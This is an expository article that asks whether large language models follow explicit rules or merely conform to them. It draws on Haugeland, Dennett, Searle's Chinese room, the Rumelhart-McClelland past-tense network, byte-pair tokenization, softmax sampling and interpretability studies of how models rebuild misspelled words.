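# Do Large Language Models Follow Explicit Rules? The Syntactic-Engine Description Tested on Trained Networks

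## What a syntactic engine is

A syntactic engine is a machine whose steps depend only on the form of its symbols, never on what they mean. When someone presses 2, +, 2 and = on a pocket calculator, its circuits react to the electrical codes of the keys, not to the number two. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the term to brains, but the idea is older and comes from logic and the first computers. More recently, writers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time.

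A language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Nobody wrote rules of English into it, and it copes with misspelled, scrambled and even meaningless text that most rule books could not handle. Yet many people who call it a syntactic engine imagine a clerk with a rule book. This picture owes much to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding them. Whether a language model applies explicit rules anywhere is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between stages of its processing. Testing this requires a criterion for what counts as applying an explicit rule.

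### Games played with pieces

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, gave an unusually clear account of the machine. He began with formal systems, which he treated as games. Whoever defines one has to specify the pieces, the starting position and the moves that the rules allow from each position. In peg solitaire the pieces are 32 pegs on a board with 33 holes, the middle hole starts empty, and the only move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and take the neighbour off. The price of the pegs makes no difference to the game, and neither does a fire in the building. A peg is in a hole or it is not, with no borderline cases, and a player can establish whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland called any system with these properties digital. (His own word for the pieces was "tokens", which in language modelling now means something else.)

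Peg solitaire can be played without pegs. Haugeland described a game in which 33 lettered and numbered dominoes move three at a time between two baskets, and showed that its positions and moves correspond one-to-one with those of peg solitaire. So the "form" that a syntactic engine responds to is whatever differences between pieces the rules take into account, not shape in the everyday sense. In a fancy chess set, every pawn may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the rules give them the same moves.

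Definiteness matters because small measurement errors spread and grow in a big system whose parts feed one another. Haugeland compared two ways of keeping track of money at poker, plastic chips and tablespoons of coloured sand, with blue, red and white standing for 100, 10 and 1. If the players can measure sand only to within 2 per cent, the six blue spoonfuls in a bet of 613 carry an error of about 12 units. That is four times the value of the three white spoonfuls, so adding them is pointless. Chips have no such error, however large the sum.

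Pieces can also have parts, which lets a short rule book cover infinitely many cases. In algebra, the pieces are formulas made from a small set of letters and signs. A rule such as "cancel a term that appears on both sides" applies to any equation with the right structure, including equations nobody has written down.

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that makes the system's moves by itself. Its symbols can still mean something to the people who use it. If the starting formulas are true under some interpretation, and the rules lead only from truths to truths, then a machine that operates only on their form will print only truths. Haugeland's motto for this was "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

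Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had already set out a more demanding idea in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger structures called expressions. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A stored program needs interpretation in this sense, because its instructions sit in memory beside the data, in the same format, and the machine must carry them out. Newell and Simon also required, among other things, that a symbol can designate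 any expression and that expressions stay the same until a process changes them.

Designation, a symbol's ability to point to another structure, is central to Newell and Simon's theory, though the theory is easily misread as one about meaningless marks. By their account, logic began with the purely formal "symbol game". Turing's work in the 1930s then showed that a machine could run from a description, and stored programs followed in the mid-1940s, but machines had symbols of this kind only with list processing, in 1956. Newell and Simon hypothesized that only physical symbol systems have what general intelligence requires, so any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be one. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false, and they knew of no rival theory specific enough to compete. A trained network that converses and writes programs challenges the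 hypothesis fairly directly, because either something like a symbol system is at work inside it or the claim that general intelligence requires one is doubtful.

Dennett was interested instead in a puzzle about brains, which he described in *Intuition Pumps* (2013). A brain's job is to extract meaning from what reaches the senses, yet its molecules respond only to shapes and forces. He argued that a semantic engine, one that reacted directly to meanings, would be as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, so the brain must be a syntactic engine that mimics a semantic one. In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy* (2010), he recalled concluding in his earliest work that a brain always does what local mechanical circumstances cause it to do, whether or not that fits the meaning of its states, but that evolution can arrange the mechanics so that it nearly always fits.

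Haugeland, confusingly, credited Dennett with the phrase "semantic engine" but used it for a machine that can exist, an automatic formal system whose outputs make sense under an interpretation. The two philosophers differ here almost entirely in terminology. More importantly, Dennett's syntactic engine need not contain explicit rules. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, highlights Dennett's method for imitating rationality by syntactic means, which is to give the device "a bag of tricks" and hope that nature will be kind.

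### Three senses of "syntactic"

So far the word "syntactic" has had two senses, and linguists use it in a third. Much of the argument about language models comes from switching between these senses.

In Dennett's sense, a "syntactic" system is form-driven, which means that its physical states, rather than their meanings, cause its behavior. This description covers calculators, brains and language models. No experiment on a language model could show it to be false, so it tells us very little about language models.

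"Syntactic" sometimes means rule-storing: the system holds rules and applies them to discrete symbols, as an algebra program does. A device can be form-driven without storing rules, as a kitchen scale is. Yet writers often move from the weak claim that a system is form-driven to the strong claim that it stores rules, without marking the change. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) first explains that symbols rather than their meanings guide syntactic manipulation, then describes a computer program as an algorithm that "mechanically applies manipulation rules". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) goes from the rule book in Searle's room to "systems of meaningless symbols, like a large language model". The strong claim requires evidence that a language model has something corresponding to the rule book.

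"Syntactic" sometimes also means grammatical, or concerned with how words form sentences. *Proof of Church's Thesis* (2012) quotes Noam Chomsky's 1957 definition of syntax, the study of how particular languages construct their sentences, and treats it as a special case of transforming strings by a finite set of rules. That may be fair as mathematics, but it is a misleading guide to machines, because a calculator stores rules but can't handle grammar, and a system might be excellent at grammar without storing any grammatical rules.

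*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) records two complaints about language models that use "syntactic" in different senses. Some critics hold that the models operate solely on syntactic relations, meaning relations between signs rather than between signs and the world. Followers of Chomsky doubt whether the models have adequate syntactic abilities at all, meaning the grammatical competence of a human speaker. Both complaints could be right, and neither settles whether the models store rules.

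Every language model follows stored rules in one sense, because it runs on a digital computer, and digital computers execute stored instructions. Those instructions make the hardware multiply and add numbers, and they contain nothing about verbs, names or carrying the one. The dispute is over whether there are also rules at the level where words and digits are the items. The multiplying and adding is compatible with either answer because, as Haugeland stressed, a physical object is a particular machine only at a particular level of description, and one object can be several machines at once.

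### Storing a rule and fitting one

An explicit rule is an instruction that a system stores and consults, so changing the instruction changes what the system does. Behaviour is merely rule-described when a rule summarises it correctly but the system stores no such rule. For example, a planet's orbit fits Newton's laws to many decimal places, although the planet does not store or consult them.

Haugeland made nearly the same distinction. He observed that particles have neither choice nor difficulty in obeying physics. A chess program follows rules in a fuller sense, and its rules are not laws of nature. Suppose one of them is his example of a rule of thumb, never to trade a queen for a pawn. If a programmer deletes that rule, the program may start making such trades, but nobody can change a planet's motion by deleting a law of physics.

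The logic-based programs of early artificial intelligence are the clearest cases of storing. Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, sketched one that detects it is approaching the edge of a cliff. Its "inference engine" retrieves stored facts about cliffs, gravity, impact and damage, deduces that it should halt, and halts. A toy car could instead have a feeler in front that cuts the motor when the table ends. "Stop at edges" describes both machines equally well. An observer who watches them only at edges cannot tell which one stores the fact about edges and which is merely built to conform to it.

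A machine can follow a rule of thumb perfectly and still lose at chess because the rule is poor. Haugeland wrote that it "can infallibly follow quite fallible rules". Whether an answer is right or wrong therefore does not show whether the machine is following a rule. The pattern of errors can be much more informative, for instance if it shows whether errors depend on the structure of the problem or on the rarity of its words.

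A stored rule also does not have to look like a rule. Haugeland describes a program as a set of pieces arranged so that the machine, in obeying its own rules, also obeys somebody else's. Training could in principle arrange the numbers in a network to the same effect. To call any part of the network a stored rule, though, one would have to find the part that produces the behaviour, change it, and see the behaviour change accordingly.

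### Four tests for an explicit rule

Four tests follow from all this. They do not always go together.

1. The symbols are discrete. Each item belongs definitely to one type or another, and the system can copy it, move it and combine it whatever it stands for. Poker chips pass and sand fails.
2. The system stores the rule and consults it. If someone alters the stored instruction, behaviour changes across the whole range of cases that the rule covers, and in the way that the altered rule predicts.
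3. The rule works on any item in its slots, new ones included. "Add -ed to the verb" has a slot for the verb, so it ought to turn the invented verb "blick" into "blicked" as readily as it turns "walk" into "walked".
4. Success does not depend on how familiar the items are or how long the input is. The schoolbook method of adding in columns serves for numbers that have never appeared in print, and for forty digits as well as for two.

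*Meaning and understanding in large language models* objects that even mechanical manipulation has to identify a mark as a symbol, which already takes a minimum of meaning. The test of discreteness answers this objection. On Haugeland's account, identifying a symbol takes no meaning, because two marks are the same symbol when the rules treat them alike. The machine does need every mark to count clearly as one symbol or another.

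The slot test and the familiarity test overlap, but they catch different failures. A system that produces nonsense for every new verb fails the slot test. A system that handles new verbs, but does somewhat worse the stranger they are, fails the familiarity test. It has something general in it, but this looks more like a habit that weakens with unfamiliarity than like a rule. Failures of length call for some caution because, as Newell and Simon noted, any real symbol system has limited resources and can carry out only so many steps in a finite time. People who know the rule for long multiplication still make mistakes on twenty-digit numbers. A collapse at great length could likewise be due to a shortage of memory, but that is a less convincing explanation for a sharp fall just beyond the lengths that occurred in training.

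Experimenters must look inside a system to tell whether it stores and consults a rule. They can test slots, familiarity and length from outside by choosing inputs well, but a system could pass all of those tests and still merely fit the rule, as the toy car does.

### The network that learned "walked"

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, which described a small network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. Children learning English add -ed to verbs they have never heard, and for a while they say "comed" and "goed", which they are unlikely to have picked up from adults. The natural explanation is that they have learned a rule and are overusing it. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to produce the same behaviour in a system that contained no rule.

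The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. A unit stood for a coarse pattern across three neighbouring sounds. To enter "walk", a fixed coding scheme broke it into overlapping triples (word-start, *w*, *aw*; then *w*, *aw*, *k*; then *aw*, *k*, word-end) and switched on the input units that matched any of them. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, 211,600 in all, and each connection had a weight, positive or negative. An output unit *i* added up the weights from the active inputs,

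$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if input *j* is on and 0 if it is off. The higher this sum stood above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit was to switch on. A separate decoder turned the output pattern back into sounds. In training, the program compared the output with the correct past tense. If a unit should have been on and was off, the program raised the weights from the active inputs a little, and in the opposite case it lowered them.

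After training on many verbs such as "look", "kick" and "talk", the network had strong connections from the input units for a final *k* to the output units for a final *k* followed by a *t* sound. Other weights copied the beginning of the verb more or less unchanged, so "walk" came out as "walked". No single weight contained the instruction to add -ed, and the network used the same weights for "take" and "come".

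This is distributed representation, in which a pattern across many numerical units carries the information and each unit also takes part in other patterns. It is the main alternative to symbols, and critics of today's language models object to it in much the same terms. Saba (2023), in *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, objects that whatever these models know about language is buried in millions of weights, "none of which is meaningful on its own". If he is right, these models do not work much like the clerk with the rule book.

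Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. Soon after the addition, it began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children do. By the end of training, it could form the past tense of many regular verbs it had never been trained on.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. Some of their objections were specific to this network. Its coding recorded which triples of sounds a word contained but not how often, so it could not distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, two different words in an Australian language. Because it represented words only by their sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. They also argued that the childlike relapse came from the sudden change in the training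 verbs, for which they found no counterpart in what children hear.

Their deeper objection was that the network had nothing that stood for "the verb". The regular rule copies any verb whole and adds the ending. The network only linked bits of sound to bits of sound, so its success with a new verb depended on how closely that verb resembled old ones. It got a third of the unseen regular verbs wrong, and some of its errors were ones no child with a rule would make, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". It could also have learned to reverse the sounds of a word about as easily as to keep them in order, although no known language forms a past tense by reversal.

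Later networks avoided many of these failures. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network that read and wrote sounds in sequence. It learned nearly all its training verbs and did well on new ones. Maria Corkery and colleagues replied in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) that such networks' answers on invented verbs varied with the random starting point and matched people's answers less well than that result suggested.

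Better past-tense scores do not settle the original dispute, because a richer network could achieve them in two ways. It may work without the rule, or training may have built the rule, including its slot, out of weights. Pinker and Prince had foreseen that a network might turn out to be only the hardware for a rule system, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for the same possibility for thought in general that year. To decide between the two explanations, researchers have to examine the inside of the network.

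### What happens to text inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Walked" may be one token or two, "walk" and "ed", depending on the model. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers set during training. The model also takes in each token's position in the sequence. Tokens are discrete, but vectors can differ from one another by any small amount, so the processing from this point on is closer to continuous than discrete.

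The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. For each token, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from some token positions to others, followed by a small network that processes each position separately.

An attention head works like this. From the vector at each position it computes, with learned weights, a query (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key (what it has to offer to a search) and a value (what it will hand over). The head at position *i* compares its query with the keys of every position up to its own and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

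$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The output is a blend of values from all the earlier positions, which seems very unlike what a symbol machine does. But if one share is close to one and the others are close to zero, the head in effect copies a single item from one place to another, as symbol machines do. Whether a given head blends or copies depends on what it learned, and often on the input.

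After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token on its list. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Text enters and leaves as discrete tokens, with many steps of arithmetic in between. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, and only the vectors change with the text. A rule the model learned in training would have to be somewhere in the weights, and the vectors would hold the items it applies to.

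### Probes and causal interventions

Researchers can read every one of these numbers, but they can't interpret a list of four thousand just by looking at it. One tool that helps is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. To test whether the model registers that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, saves the vectors at "cabinet" from some layer, and trains the probe to sort them by whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the vectors contain that information.

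A probe finds whatever in a network's activations correlates with the label, whether or not later layers use it. A powerful enough probe may also compute the distinction itself from information the model never combined. Careful studies therefore use very simple probes or check how well the same probe does on made-up labels.

In a causal intervention, the researcher goes further and changes or removes part of the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. One common version runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", then copies a vector from the second run into the same place in the first. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", that vector carried the number of the subject and the model was using it. Another version switches off an attention head, or replaces its output with an average, to find out what the model can no longer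 do. An intervention may impair the model only because the artificial vector is unlike anything that occurs in normal use, and it may do no damage because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one, so neither result proves much on its own.

Whether an experiment shows that a network stores and consults a rule also depends on what the researcher changed. Replacing a singular vector with a plural one changes an item the network operates on, like handing the clerk a different card. It leaves any instructions unchanged, and there may be none. Evidence of a stored rule has to come from changing the part of the network that performs the operation. If that part stores a rule, changing it should change the output for every sentence with the relevant structure, whether the words are familiar or not.

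## Where a language model does apply explicit rules

Explicit rules govern how text enters and leaves a language model, as well as the program that runs the arithmetic in between. Nobody seriously disputes this, but it is much less clear what it implies about how a trained network handles language.

### How letters become tokens

Most, if not all, leading models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). The method began in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that a translation network with a fixed list of tokens could handle words that were not in its training data.

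First, a program builds an ordered table of merge rules by counting pairs of neighbours. *Large Language Models* (2026) uses the string *abcababc* as an example. The most common pair is *a b*, which occurs three times, so the first rule joins *a* and *b*. The string becomes *ab c ab ab c*. The most common pair is now *ab c*, so the second rule joins *ab* and *c*. On a real collection of texts, the program continues for tens of thousands of rounds. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000, as *LLBPE* (2026) reports.

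When new text arrives, the tokenizer no longer counts anything. It splits the text into single characters (strictly speaking, bytes) and looks for neighbouring pairs that are in the table. It merges the pair whose rule is highest in the table, looks again, and stops when no rule fits. From a toy dictionary of four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues obtained four rules, with a dot for the end of a word. "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but the rules can still cut it:

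| Rule | The word after the rule |
|---|---|
| (start) | l o w e r · |
| 1. join r and · | l o w e r· |
| 2. join l and o | lo w e r· |
| 3. join lo and w | low e r· |
| 4. join e and r· | low er· |

The tokenizer's rules depend only on which letters are next to each other, even when the result happens to be a stem and an ending. GPT-2's tokenizer follows its rules perfectly, including where they give silly results. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", because the rule that joins *h* to *ing* comes before the one that joins *T* to *h* in its table. Another rule, meant to separate the possessive ending, works on "OpenAI's" but not on "OpenAI Inc.'s", where it groups the apostrophe with the full stop and leaves the *s* on its own.

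Vieira and colleagues describe the encoder as "a deterministic string rewriting process", and it passes all four tests for an explicit rule. Its symbols are discrete. If someone deletes the third rule in the table above, the encoder will leave "lo" and "w" separate in every word that contains "low", from "slowly" to "flower". It can encode invented words, because every single byte is itself a token, and it can encode strings of any length. Yet a program derived the merge rules from text, and no person wrote them. So a rule can be both learned and explicit, and we can't conclude that a network's weights contain no rules just because they come from training.

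### The arithmetic in between

Once the tokens have become vectors, a second program does little except multiply and add. Suppose the vector at some position is (3, 1), and the weights leading to one unit of the next step are 0.5 and −1. The program computes

$$0.5\times 3 + (-1)\times 1 = 0.5 .$$

A language model applies a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result on. It performs the same sequence of operations whatever the text.

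People wrote this program, and a working version needs only a few hundred lines of code. The code specifies the number of layers, the length of the vectors and what to multiply by what. It doesn't mention nouns, verbs or facts about the world. Training determines the numbers that the program multiplies, including the token vectors, which *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) counts among a transformer's adjustable parameters. The same code continues French text with weights trained on French, continues protein sequences with weights trained on proteins, and prints gibberish with random weights.

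These lines of code are explicit rules too, but they are rules about numbers. Removing the line that adds each layer's result to the residual stream makes the output incoherent on every subject, and there is no line whose removal would cause errors only in plural verbs.

### From scores to the next token

At the end of the stack of layers, the program has a score $z_i$ for every token on its list. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

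$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

A model with only three tokens to choose from might score "cup" 2, "pot" 1 and "sea" 0 as the next token after "She poured the tea into the". The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To choose a token, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "cup" if the number is below 0.67, "pot" if it is from 0.67 to 0.91, and "sea" if it is higher. It can also use the simpler "greedy" rule, which always picks the token with the highest score. Either way, the text ends when the program picks a special end marker.

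Anyone who operates a model can change these rules. If the operator strikes "cup" from the list before the softmax, "pot" gets 0.73 and "sea" 0.27, and the model will never print "cup". The network's scores alone can't reduce a token's probability to zero, because an exponential is always above zero. Vieira and colleagues examined one consequence. Hundreds of token sequences spell "Hello, world", but the merge rules produce only one of them. The others therefore never appear in training, yet the model gives all of them some probability. When the researchers added a filter that sets the probability of these impossible sequences to zero, the models' predictions on new text improved. The nonzero probabilities reveal little about the inside of the network, since the softmax would produce them even if the network had learned the merge rules perfectly. They do illustrate that a low score, unlike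 a stored prohibition, leaves a sequence possible.

### A clerk who does the sums

A patient person could carry out all these steps by hand. Searle (1980) imagines something similar in *Minds, brains, and programs*, the best-known argument about computers and meaning. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first, and a third, with rules for handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols "entirely by their shapes". The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers.

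Searle was criticizing Roger Schank's work at Yale on programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and the program has to answer whether he ate it. In the thought experiment, Searle runs such a program in Chinese and gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the story nor the questions. Running the program therefore cannot be enough for understanding Chinese.

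To run a language model, the clerk needs a different manual. He splits the Chinese text into tokens with the merge table, looks up their vectors and begins the arithmetic. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and each requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. At one operation a second, he needs about eight years per token. He then calculates the softmax, draws a random number, looks up the token it selects and pushes it under the door.

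The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 Soviet short story with much the same idea. In Anatoly Mickevich's "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student does small sums on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

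Searle's rules link Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, whereas the transformer's clerk sees Chinese only at the first and last steps and works with vectors in between. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* bases its case on this difference. Training arranges the vectors so that words with related meanings lie close together, with "shoe" nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Searle's rulebook contains no such map, so the essay declares his argument dead. But Searle had allowed for this by granting the room "any formal program you like". He also denied that his point was about machines that reach the same output by different formal principles. He held that a person could follow any such principles without understanding anything.

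Searle's argument is too general to show how language models work. The clerk's manual might be a gigantic table of conversations, like the one in a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, or it might be a grammar of Chinese or a list of weights. The clerk would understand no Chinese with any of these manuals, so his ignorance doesn't show which one he is using. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a finite manual could not consist entirely of a table, because a Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, so at least the part on arithmetic must describe a method. A large enough table could still get through any actual conversation, since every conversation is finite, but it would not have a speaker's open-ended ability. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) rule out Block's table for language models because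 the models produce text that occurs nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

### From a formal program to a merely formal model

Many people nevertheless reason that because the program is formal, the model is only a syntactic engine. Most replies to Searle concern this inference.

According to the systems reply, the clerk is just one part of a system that also includes the manual, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised everything and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Haugeland objected many years later that this confuses levels of description. Searle would only be carrying out the memorised program, and his failure to understand Chinese would not show that the system he was implementing failed to understand it.

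In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without knowing the game or even that it is a game. The person copies marks according to instructions, and it is also true that the person and the paper together play chess. Even if the person has never heard of queens, that doesn't show whether the program contains a rule about protecting the queen.

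The systems reply is weaker as a positive claim that the system understands. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* rightly objects that the reply gives no way to locate the understanding in the system or to measure it. Searle's inference fails, but that does not show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

Other critics asked about a program that simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. If running a formal program is never enough for understanding, this program doesn't understand the story either, even though it goes through the same pattern of activity as the speaker's brain. Searle accepted this, and imagined the clerk turning valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right answer came out. He argued that neither the clerk nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the brain's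 formal structure but not its causal powers.

The same reasoning may also apply to real brains. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, observes that if a language model "at bottom" only strings together pieces of text, a person at bottom only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that the firing yields meaning. Searle could reply that neurons have the right biology. That view is possible, but the argument would then depend on biology instead of the formality of the program. He also conceded that human beings are "the instantiations of any number of computer programs" and that they can think, so a thing can have a correct formal description without being merely formal. David Chalmers parodied the inference with a cake: a recipe is purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot produce a cake.

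Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about rule-based programs like Schank's, but they did not extend his conclusion to neural networks. The Churchlands thought the brain itself transforms vectors rather than manipulating symbols by rules. The difference between rule-based programs and neural networks did not affect Searle's question, which was whether any computation is enough for a mind, but it matters a great deal to whether a language model applies rules to words.

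### Recent defenders of the syntax-only view

Searle's argument has plenty of recent supporters. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) hold that a language model works by applying "a gigantically long equation" whose parameters come from samples of text. They argue that writers have intentions but a written sentence keeps only traces of them, in the relations between its symbols, so a model fitted to those relations has only syntax. This argument is about meaning and depends on the claim that meaning requires a speaker's intentions. It does not support the picture of the model as a clerk consulting rules of language. Landgrebe and Smith describe the model as a statistical approximation of its training texts, and such an approximation could conform to rules without storing any.

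Rapaport also says that language models operate syntactically. He counts every relation among the tokens themselves as syntax, however subtle, and reserves "semantics" for relations to the outside world. By that definition, a model that handles only text is syntactic whatever goes on inside it. He does not think this rules out understanding, and has long argued that understanding could itself be a form of syntax.

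*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) gives a more formal version, describing a model with fixed weights as a "finite syntactic system" in which every token is a symbol and every greedy choice is a step that rewrites the text so far. This description is accurate, but a similar one exists for any machine with a finite number of possible inputs. Written out most literally, it needs one rule for each text the model could receive. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a list of 50,257, so the number of rules has more than 4,800 digits, and no computer could store them all. The model's behaviour in this case is only rule-described.

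*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) also cites the Chinese room to illustrate a limit of language models, but it aims to train a model to carry out an arithmetic procedure, which it treats as a largely unsolved problem for neural networks. Searle's clerk carries out procedures without fail. So does the computer running the language model, which multiplies correctly whatever the text is about. That doesn't mean the model can reliably execute a procedure on the digits in its text.

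Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a similar mistake, that of concluding that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because it was trained to predict the next token. They object that this ignores the later rounds of training, in which developers adjust the model for other purposes, such as giving helpful answers. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. This second error is more serious, because even a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate if translating helps it predict. Avoiding the fallacy does not prove that a model reasons. Millière and Buckner stress that models' successes are often brittle, and that researchers have to examine the trained model to find out what it can do.

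For the same reason, only multiplying and adding does not rule out applying explicit rules. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, contains nothing about wages, but a computer applies rules about wages when the interpreter runs a payroll script. The script is just data to the interpreter. A network's weights are likewise data to the program that multiplies them, and that program's code is the same whether or not the weights contain something like a script.

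The formal program makes a language model a syntactic engine only in the sense that every digital computer is one, whatever it is running. Suppose a laptop has both an old-fashioned grammar checker and a language model, and both correct "The keys is" to "The keys are". The laptop is a syntactic engine in both cases. A programmer can find the grammar checker's line about plural subjects and delete it, but whether the language model's weights contain anything comparable is a separate question.

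## How models process misspelled, scrambled and ungrammatical text

A grammar of three rules is enough to show how a rule-following program can fail on bad input:

$$\text{S}\to\text{NP VP}\qquad \text{NP}\to\text{the N}\qquad \text{VP}\to\text{V}$$

In a simple grammar, a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, a noun phrase is "the" followed by a noun, and a verb phrase is a verb. A word list gives "dog" and "cat" as nouns and "barked" and "slept" as verbs. A parser is a program that tries to build a string from such rules. Given "the dog barked", it combines "the" and "dog" into a noun phrase, treats "barked" as a verb phrase, and joins the two into a sentence. Given "dog the barked", it can label the same words, but no rule combines a noun with a "the" that comes after it, so the parser returns nothing. It also returns nothing for "teh dog barked", because "teh" is in neither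 the rules nor the word list.

Language models often give the right answer to a badly written question, and this needs explaining. Returning some output means little on its own, because the softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, even in a network with random weights.

### One misspelled word on its way through

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They then inserted a letter or digit into the words that mattered most, changing "young" to "youneg", for example. "Young" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so the network starts with the vectors of two unrelated pieces.

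Tokenizers split many correctly spelled words too, so these models routinely put words together from pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this process in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers and seven billion weights. They took words that are normally one token, split them at random, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. About halfway through the layers, the closest match was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. When they misspelled the words by swapping, dropping or adding a letter, the figure was only about 40 per cent. So the middle layers often hold the intended word, but for many misspellings the closest match is a different token.

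In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out how models combine the pieces of a split word. They used pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or", which end in the same token. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" well and "error" badly. They copied the output of the second layer's attention heads from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which then ended with a vector close to that of "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this change closed 53 per cent of the gap between failure and success. The heads evidently pass on something specific to the first piece, and the small network that follows them combines it with the last piece. All twelve models in the study had the same two stages. When a model fails to rebuild a word, its predictions of the next token can also go wrong. Llama 2 suggests continuations such as "technology" after "ad|vanced", but "raft" and "iet" after "advance|d", as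 if the *d* had begun "draft" or "diet".

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to looking up a word in a list. Kaplan and colleagues describe a soft "inner lexicon", in which several vectors combine to form a word. Busigin and Pinter reject lookup because the match with the whole word changed smoothly, without any threshold, when they multiplied the small network's output by factors from 0 to 4. This evidence is weaker than they take it to be, because they scaled the step's output rather than its input. Even if the network had retrieved a whole stored vector, adding half of it would have given an intermediate result.

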